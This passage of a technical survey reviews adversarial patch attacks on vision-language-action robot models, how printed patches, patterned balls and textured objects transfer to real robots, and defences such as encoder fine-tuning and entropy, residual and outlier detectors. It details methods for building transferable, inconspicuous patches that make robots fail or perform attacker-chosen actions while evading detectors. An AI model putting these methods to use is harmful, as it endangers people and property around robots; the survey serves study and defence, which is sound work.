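Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, to transfer from one VLA to others. They start from a comparison of the features that two VLAs compute for the same images. A single linear map from one set of features to the other explained about 65 per cent of the variance. If $A^\star$ is that map, and the part it fails to explain changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when the patch appears, then

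$$\|\Delta\mathbf{g}\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A^\star)\,\|\Delta\mathbf{z}\|_2-\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ is the change that the patch causes in the attacker's model and $\Delta\mathbf{g}$ the change in the target. The factor $\sigma_{\min}(A^\star)$, the smallest singular value of the map, is the least by which it can stretch any vector.

The inequality is correct but guarantees little in practice. A map between large feature spaces can easily have a smallest singular value near zero, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound holds for any patch. Lu and colleagues report the explained variance and near-perfect correlations along the best-matched directions, but these statistics do not rule this out. A large change in the target's features may also leave its actions unchanged. The argument is better read as a reason to try the attack than as proof that it transfers.

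The main loss adds up the absolute changes in all the features and includes a contrastive term like EDPA's, except that it compares whole images in a batch rather than squares within one image. Lu and colleagues add three further components:

- **Hardened images.** Before each round of patch updates, an inner loop finds faint noise, at most 2/255 per pixel, that reduces the damage the patch does. The patch then has to work despite the noise. This imitates a model trained to resist attacks, because attacks made on such models tend to transfer better.
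- **Attention capture.** This loss takes the 30 per cent of instruction tokens that attend most to the image. It rewards extra attention from them to the patch, penalises extra attention elsewhere, and requires the patch to gain more than any other square by a set margin.
- **Semantic mismatch.** This loss pulls the average feature of the squares under the patch towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and pushes it away from the robot's actual instruction.

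The attention loss uses the language model, so the attacker needs more than an encoder, but only from the substitute VLA.

Patches made on an OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite reduced the success rate of an OFT model trained on all four suites from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. The best earlier attack reduced it to 41.25 per cent. Patches made from real-world images in BridgeData V2 were weaker and reduced it to 40.25 per cent, compared with 65 per cent under UADA. On OFT models trained separately for each suite, patches made from simulated images reduced success from 97 to 43.5 per cent, and patches made from real images reduced it to 61.5 per cent.

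Nearly all of this comes from the feature loss. In the last of these settings, removing it raised the task success rate from 61.5 to 85.75 per cent, while removing any one of the other three components raised it by 2 points or less. With 400 attempts the sampling error is nearly 5 points, so the tests do not show that capturing attention helps a patch transfer. Oddly, the attack was weaker when the semantic loss used only action phrases (71.25 per cent task success) or only direction phrases (75 per cent) than when there was no semantic loss (63.5 per cent).

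### VLA-Hijack

Wang and colleagues' patches resemble the joints of a robot arm, and in *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this resemblance as a clue to how VLAs work. They argue that a model has to find its own arm in the image before it can work out how to move towards an object. If the model mistakes a patch for the arm, it therefore has the wrong starting point for every movement.

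The first test used an ordinary picture of a robot arm that filled 5 per cent of the image. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite to 66.2 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for random noise. On the Goal suite, however, it raised the failure rate only 4 percentage points more than noise did.

The attack itself tries to erase the real arm from the features and put a false one where the patch is. To erase the arm, it minimises the similarity between clean and attacked tokens, weighted by how much attention each square normally gets in the encoder's last layer:

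$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}'_i)}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad W_i = 1+2\cdot\frac{S_i-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

$S_i$ is the attention on square $i$, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}'_i$ are the square's clean and attacked tokens. The weights run from 1 to 3, so the least attended background square still counts a third as much as the most attended square. The loss gives the arm extra weight only to the extent that the encoder attends to it.

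To create the false arm, the attack switches between two losses every five steps. One moves the tokens under the patch towards the text vectors for words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw". The other moves them towards the average feature of the real arm, which Fu and colleagues cut out of a clean image with a segmentation model. Optimising both losses at once was less effective, which they attribute to conflicting gradients.

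Patches made using OpenVLA's Spatial version caused 99.6 to 100 per cent of attempts to fail on all four OpenVLA versions. UniVLA, which is built on the same VLM, failed 73.6 per cent of attempts on average, against 6.9 per cent with random noise. CronusVLA, which uses several frames and outputs continuous actions, failed only 21.1 per cent, against 9.6 per cent with noise. Fu and colleagues report an average transfer failure rate of 61.6 per cent, but the rate depends heavily on the target model.

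The comparison by Fu and colleagues probably overstates how much their attack improves on earlier ones. They report that UADA patches made from BridgeData V2 caused OpenVLA to fail about 36 per cent of attempts, hardly more than random noise did. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that UADA patches made from the same data caused it to fail every time. The results probably differ because Fu and colleagues optimised for only 500 steps. They also did not test EDPA or UPA-RFAS.

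### Phantom robots and widespread changes

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* measured how far these patches turned each square's visual token away from its clean direction, and how closely the token matched typical features of the robot.

UADA mainly changed the tokens where the patch lay, giving them strongly robot-like features. The study calls this a phantom robot, because the effect resembles adding a second arm to the scene. UPA-RFAS had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had noted that their patches do not imitate objects, but the encoder can give an image robot-like features even if it does not look like a robot to a person.

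VLA-Hijack instead weakened the robot-like features at the real arm and changed tokens across the whole image. The study suggests that an attack cannot easily suppress the arm alone. The loss also contributes, since its weights reward changes in every square. The same reasoning does not explain EDPA. Its main loss also covers every square, but the study groups it with the attacks on how the model sees the robot.

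To test the idea more directly, the study added an unoptimised image of a second arm to the camera view. OpenVLA's success rate fell to between 1 and 7 per cent, depending on the suite. The study used no control image of the same size, so part of the drop may come from covering the scene. Another test penalised UADA for changing the features of the real arm. As the penalty grew, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. So UADA seems to depend on the smaller token changes at the arm as well as the larger ones at the patch.

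*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a patch changes tokens that it does not cover. It studies world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. The patch covers 6.5 per cent of the image and is optimised to change the encoder's output as much as possible. Before the encoder's attention layer, less than 1 per cent of the total squared change lay outside the patch area. The share rose to 71 per cent after that layer and 79 per cent in the final output. For a random patch, the share stayed near 1 per cent throughout.

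A patch can change the attention weights $A$, the values $V$ or both. The change in the output $H$ is

$$\Delta H = \Delta U + (A\,\Delta V+\Delta A\,V+\Delta A\,\Delta V)\,W_O$$

where $U$ is the input that bypasses the attention step and $W_O$ is a fixed matrix. The largest term was the last one, in which weights and values change together. Restoring either the clean weights or the clean values removed most of the spread. So in this encoder it was not enough for other squares to attend to the patch, because the patch also had to supply altered values for them to copy. Nearly the same vector was then added to every square outside the patch.

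There is less agreement on why robots are so sensitive to images of arms. Xu and colleagues think the encoder overfits because robot datasets are small and a fixed camera shows the arm in every frame. They note that $\pi_0$, which saw wrist-camera images from the start of its robot training, resisted EDPA best, and that the patches made for it looked least like arms. Its joint-angle input, which the original OpenVLA lacks, could also explain its resistance. But $\pi_0$ generates actions differently too, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

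### How well the patches transfer

Patches transfer more reliably between tasks than between models. The consistency study optimised each patch on the Spatial suite alone and then tested it on all four. On OpenVLA, EDPA and UPA-RFAS left success rates of 0 to 1 per cent on every suite, and VLA-Hijack left at most 7 per cent. For $\pi_0$, the study made the patches on $\pi_0$ itself and found these success rates:

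| Patch | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 93 | 85 |
| EDPA | 72 | 95 | 94 | 65 |
| UPA-RFAS | 53 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| VLA-Hijack | 12 | 25 | 40 | 8 |
| Image of a second arm | 59 | 61 | 36 | 25 |

EDPA had no measurable effect on the Object and Goal suites, but Xu and colleagues had reported a large one. In their test of patches made on the Spatial suite, $\pi_0$ failed 30.3 per cent of attempts on Object and 42.7 per cent on Goal, about 30 points more than without a patch. The two studies probably used different versions of $\pi_0$, because Xu and colleagues' version failed 41 per cent of clean attempts on the Long suite and the other study's failed 15 per cent. Differences in how they placed the patches may also matter. The effect of EDPA on $\pi_0$ is therefore much less certain than its effect on OpenVLA.

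VLA-Hijack clearly works on $\pi_0$, which Fu and colleagues had not tried it on. This does not settle whether their explanation is right, because the attack disturbs the whole image as well as the arm. The second arm is better evidence for their explanation, because even without any optimisation it did more harm than EDPA on all four suites.

None of these results shows that a patch can transfer from OpenVLA to $\pi_0$. Lu and colleagues tested this with UPA-RFAS. The success rate of $\pi_0$ fell only from 92 to 86 per cent with patches made on simulated images, and to 83.5 per cent with patches made on real ones. They did not test a random patch for comparison, so covering part of the scene could explain much of the drop.

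A patch can transfer almost completely between models that share an encoder. *TAPDreamer* made a patch using only six frames from one LIBERO task and the public encoder that the world action models share. The patch cut FastWAM's success rate across 40 tasks from 97.65 per cent to zero. It also reduced the success rates of two versions of DreamWAM to 1.45 and 1 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent under random patches. On a second benchmark, a patch made in the same way cut Motus's success rate from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent. Operators who use a public encoder with its weights unchanged should therefore expect that attackers can prepare a patch without seeing the rest of the model.

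### Training the encoder to ignore patches

The encoder is also an obvious place to defend. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to give the same output with and without a patch, using the original encoder $\mathcal{E}^{\text{orig}}$ as the reference:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\;\; \tfrac12\big\|\mathcal{E}(v)-\mathcal{E}^{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2+\tfrac12\big\|\mathcal{E}(v')-\mathcal{E}^{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2$$

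Here $v$ is a clean image and $v'$ is the same image with a patch. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the encoder to ignore the patch. The patches come from EDPA while it is still running. EDPA restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder is trained on many different patches. The rest of the VLA is unchanged, and the robot runs no slower.

With the new encoder, the average failure rate against EDPA fell from 100 to 65.8 per cent. It also fell against two attacks not included in the training, from 97.4 to 78.3 per cent for UADA and from 97.4 to 61.4 per cent for UPA. With random noise, the model failed 27.2 per cent of attempts, almost the same as its 26.8 per cent with no patch. The new encoder therefore copes well with an ordinary obstruction, but optimised patches still make most attempts fail, and on the Long suite EDPA caused 91.2 per cent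 to fail. Xu and colleagues also warn that a training patch sometimes covers an important object. The encoder then learns to output features of an object hidden from view, which could make it less accurate.

A later attack defeats the defence almost completely. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) optimised patches to disrupt the encoder's features and to draw attention away from the tokens that determine the action. OpenVLA with the fine-tuned encoder failed 96.6 per cent of attempts against these patches. On a real robot arm, the success rate was 72 per cent without a patch. Under this attack, it was 23 per cent with the original encoder and 40.7 per cent with Xu and colleagues' defence.

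*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also proposes a stronger version of the defence, which trains the encoder to keep that attention where it would be on a clean image. With this version, the average failure rate was 23.5 per cent with no patch and 28.6 per cent under the new attack, even with the patch re-optimised on the defended model. Without the attention term, the failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 17 to 87.5 per cent. That fits the older finding that attention is a weak point, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and the re-optimised patch used the same loss that the defence targets.

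## From an optimised image to an object in the room

In most of the tests described so far, a program pasted the patch into the camera image. An attacker in a real room has to put a physical object in front of the camera, which can weaken the patch's effect, as Wang and colleagues found with a real robot arm.

### What changes in front of the camera

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can, and the light in the room alters the printed colours further. Blur from movement or poor focus removes fine detail, and so does shrinking the camera image to the size the model accepts. Patches optimised pixel by pixel usually contain a lot of fine detail. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* therefore penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, on the reasoning that smooth textures survive printing errors and changes in lighting better. Dropping the penalty made almost no difference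 in simulation, where patches are not printed.

The area a patch fills in the image shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. A print that fills 5 per cent of the image at one metre fills 1.25 per cent at two metres. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, digital patches filling 5 per cent of the image made OpenVLA fail 99 per cent of attempts on the Spatial suite. Patches of 2 per cent made it fail 77 per cent, and those of 1 per cent or less had a modest effect. Moving a print from one metre to two could therefore remove most of its effect.

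A flat print also looks narrower from the side, appearing half as wide at 60 degrees from head-on. Even a small shift changes the input to the encoder, because the edges of the 14-pixel squares cut through different parts of the pattern. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes with flat patches of the kind Wang and colleagues designed. The failure rate fell from 100 per cent to 67.4 per cent when they varied the camera angle, and to 63.4 per cent when they rotated the objects.

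The robot's own arm can pass in front of a patch and hide it. A camera on the wrist moves with the hand, so the patch keeps changing in size and angle and may leave the frame. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* tested how much this matters, using a patterned ball and a simulated robot with one camera overhead and two on its wrists. When all three cameras could see the ball, the success rate of $\pi_0$ on the easier version of the tasks fell by 39.9 percentage points. The drop was 31.2 points when two cameras could see it and 18.6 when only one could. Extra cameras therefore weaken the attack if some of them cannot see the ball, but they do not stop it. A larger ball, 5 cm in radius instead of 3, did less harm because it often extended past the edge of the image.

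### Expectation over transformation

With expectation over transformation (EoT), a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published in 2018, the attacker optimises a patch for many viewing conditions at once. Lu and colleagues write the goal in roughly this form:

$$p^\star=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[J\big((1-m_T)\odot x+m_T\odot T(p)\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a shear or a change of position, drawn from a chosen range $\mathcal{T}$. The mask $m_T$ marks where the transformed patch $T(p)$ lands in the image $x$, and $J$ is the quantity that the attacker maximises. The attacker cannot compute the average over every possible transformation, so they draw new ones at random for each update of the patch. Over many updates, this approximates the average.

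To see why averaging helps, suppose an attacker expects ten viewing angles and has two candidate patterns. Pattern A causes an error of 1.0 at one angle and 0.1 at each of the others, an average of 0.19. Pattern B causes an error of 0.5 at every angle. Optimising for the single best angle would favour A, but optimising for the average would favour B, which is much more useful on a table where the attacker cannot control the view. In a real optimisation, details that work only in one exact alignment tend to cancel out over many updates, while features that work in most alignments accumulate.

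Wang and colleagues use a simple range of transformations, a random rotation by an angle $\theta$ followed by a random shear:

$$T=\begin{bmatrix}1 & sh_y\\ sh_x & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

A shear only roughly imitates a tilted print because it keeps opposite sides of the patch parallel, whereas in a real photograph the far edge looks shorter than the near one. The formula also leaves out distance, lighting and blur, which Chen and colleagues include in their version. A wider range of transformations prepares the patch for more situations but forces a compromise between them.

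In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested each patch upright and without any transformation. They measured their failure rate of up to 100 per cent under ideal geometry, so the lower rate of 43 per cent on a real robot is unsurprising. EoT recovers only some of the loss. When Chen and colleagues tested flat patches on a real arm, the failure rate was 40.8 to 50.8 per cent without their version of EoT and 49.8 to 56.6 per cent with it.

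### Flat prints, plain and natural-looking

Once the pattern exists, an attacker only has to leave a flat print of it where the camera can see it. The print works best facing the camera. In the real-robot test of *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the print was 18 cm square and stood on a rigid support that kept it turned towards an overhead camera. Such a print is conspicuous in a robot's workspace. It also has clear features for a detector to look for, since most optimised patches have a hard edge and colours that change abruptly from pixel to pixel.

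DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, hides these signs. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from a noisy image and removes the noise step by step. The attacker takes an ordinary picture, adds some noise to its compressed code and has the model remove it. After each step, the attacker nudges the code towards a version that makes the robot perform a chosen action, then pulls it part of the way back to where it would have been without any nudging. The final picture has recognisable content but still steers the robot.

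The study compared DURA with three attacks by Wang and colleagues, using 80 cropped images per attack and six measures of image quality. Two of the measures are close to what a simple detector might check: the average colour difference across the edge of the patch and the average difference between neighbouring pixels inside it. Across the six measures, DURA's images were the closest overall to the same scenes without a patch. The images were digital composites from a single LIBERO suite, and no people judged them, so the result does not show that a worker would overlook the printed patch.

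DURA also lets the attacker choose what the robot does. In simulation, OpenVLA performed the attacker's chosen action in 82 per cent of steps when the attacker had the model's gradients, and in 67.3 per cent when the attacker saw only its outputs, compared with 25 per cent without a patch. The attacker can choose to keep the arm still, which would not set off a detector that looks for violent movements.

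An attacker without gradients needs many queries to gain this control. The default budget is 204,800 queries per patch. At OpenVLA's rate of about six actions per second, that would take more than nine hours even if each query involved a single image, and the method tests each candidate on a batch of images. An attacker could run the queries on a private copy of the model, but the owner of a proprietary robot might well notice that many requests.

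### Patterned balls and textured objects

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* uses a ball with an optimised texture as its universal adversarial object. A ball never turns edge-on to a camera, so the attacker does not need to aim it. In the simulated tests, the researchers placed it at random in the workspace and required only that at least two cameras could see it. Optimising the texture took about a week on a data-centre graphics card. For each update, the method runs the robot's task twice, once with a small change added to all the pixels and once with the same change subtracted, and compares the outcomes.

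The study tested $\pi_0$ and RDT, a VLA that generates actions by diffusion, on 13 simulated two-armed tasks. With varied lighting and materials, and irrelevant objects on the table, average success fell from roughly a third to about 2 per cent for both models. The study did not test a plain ball of the same size for comparison.

A ball with an adversarial texture is harder for a detector to recognise as a patch than a flat print is. Many household objects have the same round outline, so the detector has to tell the ball apart from ordinary clutter. The visible part of the texture also changes as a wrist camera moves.

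Chen and colleagues put the pattern on the object that the robot has to handle, so nothing extra appears in the scene. Their main difficulty was that LIBERO's simulator provides no gradients for an object's appearance. They solved it by drawing the object a second time, in a renderer that does, and pasting it over the simulated scene:

$$\mathbf{O}_t=\mathbf{m}_t\odot\mathbf{x}^{\text{fg}}_t+(1-\mathbf{m}_t)\odot\mathbf{x}^{\text{bg}}_t$$

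This formula has the same structure as the one for pasting a flat patch, but the mask $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the object's own outline at time $t$, and the foreground $\mathbf{x}^{\text{fg}}_t$ shows the texture from the correct angle and in matching light. The pattern therefore turns with the object. In simulation, the failure rate stayed between about 81 and 88 per cent as camera angle, rotation and position changed.

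An attempt lasts hundreds of frames, and a texture that affects the robot only while the arm is approaching may do little harm. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to frames in which the image features change quickly or abruptly. In one run, the frame where the robot grasped the object got a weight of 0.90, and the first frame got 0.20. With this weighting, the texture made OpenVLA fail 88.1 per cent of attempts, up from 82.1 per cent with equal weights.

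With the texture, $\pi_0$ also failed 71.8 per cent of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed 69.3 per cent, compared with 10.7 and 7.4 per cent with random noise on the same objects. The textures transferred between models better than most flat patches. Those made on OpenVLA caused $\pi_0$ to fail about 40 per cent of attempts on average, whereas Lu and colleagues' patches barely affected $\pi_0$. This is likely because the robot has to look at the object to grasp it, so it cannot ignore the pattern.

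This attack requires the most from the attacker, who needs a 3D model of the object and has to replace or recolour something the robot will use. It may also be the hardest to detect. The pattern ends at the real edge of an object that belongs in the scene, and Chen and colleagues found that even textures they call nearly imperceptible raised failure rates sharply. Blacking out the suspicious area would not let the robot complete its task, because it could no longer see the object it has to pick up.

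### Results on real robots

The table collects the real-robot results of these studies.

| Study | Robot and cameras | Object in view | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UR10e arm, one fixed camera | Flat print | 100 in total | Just over 43% failed, counting only tasks that the robot could do without the patch |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | ROKAE arm, overhead camera | Flat print, 18 cm square | 50 per task and condition, two tasks | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
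| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | Aloha two-armed robot | Patterned ball, 3 cm in radius | Five tasks, number of trials not stated | Average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% (RDT) and from 60.2% to 28.4% ($\pi_0$) |
| Chen and colleagues | Franka arm, one camera | Textured 3D-printed objects | 100 per task | 66.8–67.6% failed, against 40.8–50.8% with a flat patch |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Franka arm, one fixed camera | Natural-looking print | Demonstration on one task | The arm stopped when the print appeared, resumed without it, and stopped again when it returned |

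Samples of this size can show that an effect exists but not measure it precisely. If 43 of 100 attempts fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 34 and 53 per cent. A fall from 72 to 12 per cent, with 50 trials per condition, is far too large to be due to chance, but the true drop could be between about 45 and 75 percentage points.

Some of the 43 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues may be ordinary failures. They left out cases in which the robot failed without a patch, but a robot that has succeeded once can still fail the next time by chance. None of the figures in the table has a comparison with an unoptimised print or a plain ball in the same place. In simulation, such controls lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 5 to 20 points, which is small compared with a 60-point drop but not compared with 43 per cent.

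More trials with the same printed patch would show how well that patch works in that room and under that lighting, but would not settle how well the method works in general. In Tae and Lee's simulations, three patches made with the same loss had very different effects on $\pi_{0.5}$.

The results for the patterned ball deserve extra caution. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* reports that 81 to 82 per cent of the simulated drop in success remained on the real robot, where success fell by 25.6 and 31.8 percentage points. The share that remained was between 79 and 84 per cent for all ten combinations of model and task. With 100 trials per condition, chance would typically move each share by 15 to 25 points. Such even results are hard to explain without a very large number of trials, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

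Differences in set-up probably explain much of the variation between studies. The largest drops came from a big print that faced the camera, which avoids most of the problems with angle and distance. Chen and colleagues tested flat patches and textures on the same robot, so their comparison is more informative about the form of the attack. Their rates are not whole percentages, as rates from exactly 100 trials would be, so they are presumably averages over several tasks. If so, the texture's lead of at least 10 points over the flat patch with EoT is probably real.

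### Patterns that need no optimisation

A pattern that nobody optimised can still mislead some robots. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in its left and right images and measuring the offset between the two positions. On regular stripes, several positions match equally well. If an object 7 metres away has an offset of 12 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, offsets of 8 and 16 pixels also fit, giving distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance, and found the weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency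 braking. Not every repeated pattern works: *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a simple repeated patch at 7 metres gave an almost correct estimate of 7.1 metres. But the University of Florida points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error, so an alarm for this pattern would not by itself indicate an attack.

Drones and ground robots also use stereo cameras to avoid obstacles. The university says the weakness could affect them, though the demonstration it describes used a car. *DoubleStar* (2021) had earlier attacked obstacle avoidance with light instead of a printed pattern. When two bright lights shone into a stereo camera, the depth algorithm treated them as a single object and reported a nearby obstacle that did not exist. Earlier research cited in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports that patches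 can also disrupt visual SLAM, the process by which a moving robot maps its surroundings and locates itself. A navigating robot may pass a patch in seconds and see it from a different distance in every frame, so failure rates measured with a fixed arm and camera are a poor guide to how it would perform.

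## Detectors that examine the pixels

The most direct way to detect a patch is to check the camera image before the robot's model processes it. An optimised patch often has more colours and sharper detail than its surroundings, so a program can search for regions with unusual statistics. This kind of detector rarely needs the model's weights, and an operator can add it without retraining the model. Researchers developed most of these methods for programs that label photographs or find people in them. They judged the methods by how well those programs worked after the suspicious region had been blurred, filled in or blacked out. A robot operator who wants an alarm instead needs a method that decides whether each frame contains a patch.

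### Entropy and sharp edges

Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in a region are. If a fraction $p_v$ of the pixels has the value $v$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

In a flat 8-by-8 block, all 64 pixels have the same value and the entropy is 0 bits. If all 64 values differ, each makes up 1/64 of the block, and the entropy is 64 × 1/64 × 6 = 6 bits.

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared 50-by-50-pixel windows from patches and ordinary photographs. The average entropy of the patches was about 30 per cent higher. When they optimised a patch starting from a plain image, its entropy soon exceeded that of natural images and approached that of random noise.

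Their method, Jedi, slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position. It keeps the positions where the entropy exceeds a threshold:

$$thr=\mu_{clean}+(w_{tolerance}+w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

Here $\mu_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images. The operator sets $w_{tolerance}$ according to how many false alarms are acceptable, and $w_{image}$ adjusts the threshold to the current image. With a mean of 4 bits, a standard deviation of 0.8 and weights that add up to 2, the threshold is 5.6 bits. Jedi then discards small scattered spots, which are usually the edges of ordinary objects. It completes the outline with a small neural network trained on the shapes of patches, then fills the region with the surrounding colours.

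*SpaNN* (2025) turns Jedi into a detector by running the model on the image before and after the filling-in step and reporting an attack if the prediction changes. A robot's action always changes slightly when its input does, so a VLA would need a threshold on the size of the change.

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the true and predicted regions overlapped by more than half of their combined area. Jedi located 87 to 93 per cent of patches in three tests, on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and CASIA images. In a fourth test, with natural-looking patches on outdoor photographs from the INRIA set, it located only 38.8 per cent. The 90 per cent average in the paper's abstract matches the first three tests, but the average over all four is 78 per cent.

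A second family of methods measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS; Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) estimates where sharp differences are concentrated and smooths the image there. In the fourth test, LGS located 73.1 per cent of the patches. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used edge detection in a similar way, and the regions they predicted overlapped the actual patches by more than 88 per cent on a selection of images.

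A block can have high entropy but small gradients, or the reverse, because entropy depends only on which values occur, while gradients also depend on how those values are arranged. The table gives both measures for some invented 8-by-8 blocks, with brightness from 0 to 255.

| Block | Entropy (bits) | Average step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tabletop | 0 | 0 |
| Soft shading on a bowl, 64 levels in order | 6 | 4.5 |
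| Barcode with lines one pixel wide | 1 | 128 |
| Noisy patch, 64 levels spread over the full range in random order | 6 | about 87 |
| Smooth patch, four bands 20 levels apart | 2 | 4.3 |

The shading has the same entropy as the noisy patch but tiny gradients. The barcode has low entropy but a high gradient score. A label with a speckled print could match the noisy patch on both measures, because neither depends on what the pattern does to the model. The smooth patch scores low on both and would go undetected. It might also do less harm, since Tarchoun and colleagues found that patches restricted to low entropy lost most of their effect on an image classifier.

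### Residuals and reconstruction errors

A denoising program removes fine, irregular detail from an image. The part it removes, called the residual, can reveal a patch:

$$R(x)=x-g(x;\sigma)$$

where $g$ is the denoiser and $\sigma$ sets how strongly it smooths. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, trained a small neural network to tell the residuals of clean and attacked images apart. They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, and trained the detector on patches that could change each pixel only slightly.

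The detector was better at recognising strong patches than weak ones. When the patch's pixels could take any value, the AUROC was 0.9999, and the detector could catch 95 per cent of attacks with almost no false positives. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the AUROC was 0.93, and catching 95 per cent of attacks meant flagging 26 per cent of clean images. But these weak patches fooled the classifier only 16 per cent of the time, so fewer of the missed attacks did any harm.

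Very small patches leave little residual, so Arvinte and colleagues also raised an alarm when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. With this rule, only two of 300 successful single-pixel attacks went undetected. The rule did not help much against an attacker who could try many positions for an ordinary patch. At the default setting, only 8 per cent of images were safe at every position tried. A stricter setting protected about half of the images but flagged 17 per cent of clean ones. A detector can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC, which averages over random positions, and still miss the patch at some positions.

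Other detectors use a network that learns to redraw normal images and has trouble with anything unfamiliar. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, score an image by the difference between the original and the redrawn version:

$$\Delta_{recon}=\frac{\|x_{recon}-x\|_2}{\text{height}\times\text{width}}$$

The network redraws the image from the classifier's internal description of the class it predicted. If a patch makes the classifier mistake a 3 for an 8, the redrawn image will look more like an 8 and differ greatly from the input image. A VLA doesn't predict a class, so a robot would need a version that redraws the whole scene.

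Deng and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean images, which fixes the false positive rate at 5 per cent. At that rate, a robot that processes six images per second would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds on average.

They also found that detection tended to get worse as the images became more complex, from handwritten digits to small photographs. One possible reason is that a patch raises the score less when the rest of the image is also redrawn poorly. Suppose a patch covers 5 per cent of the image and its redrawn pixels are off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other pixels are off by 0.05, the patch raises the score by about 66 per cent. In a cluttered scene where the other pixels are off by 0.15, the same patch raises it by only 7 per cent. Scoring each region separately reduces this problem, but a harmless object that the network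 has never seen can still have a large error.

### Regions that do not fit the scene

Some methods compare each part of an image with the rest of the same image. *Anomaly Unveiled* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) cuts an image into overlapping squares, each 40 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of pixel values. It then groups the squares with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm in which a square starts or extends a cluster if it has at least a set number of neighbours within a set distance. The method treats squares in no cluster as outliers and replaces their pixels with the average colour.

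In their ImageNet test, the patch of Brown and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 78.4 to 38.8 per cent, and the defence restored it to 67.1 per cent. They compare this with 64.3 per cent for Jedi, but that figure matches the one in Jedi's own paper, where the classifier was less accurate on clean images to begin with. The 2.8-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

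The reported settings are also hard to interpret. A step of 8 pixels gives 576 squares on an image 224 pixels wide, but the minimum is 1,201 neighbours, so every square would be an outlier unless the image was larger or each colour channel was counted separately. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) later combined outlier detection with dimension reduction, which describes each piece of the image with fewer numbers.

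On a robot's worktable, a region that looks different from the rest of the image is weak evidence of an attack. A red mug on a plain surface may be the only thing of its kind in view, and it may also be the object the robot has to pick up.

PAD, which Jing, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses two clues to find suspicious areas. The content of a patch has little connection with its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it was made separately. A general-purpose segmentation model called SAM then traces the outlines of the suspicious areas so that PAD can remove them. PAD needs no examples of patches. Image quality is probably a weaker clue for a printed patch, because the camera captures the print and the scene through the same lens.

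*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that PAD worked well on digital images but did worse than many other methods on photographs of printed patches. It tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. It also took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for OpenVLA to produce about 180 actions.

A much faster method appeared in 2026. Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, in *AntiStyler* (2026), start from the observation that patches resemble random noise in their texture. They describe texture by a Gram matrix, which records how strongly the features of an image network occur together:

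$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

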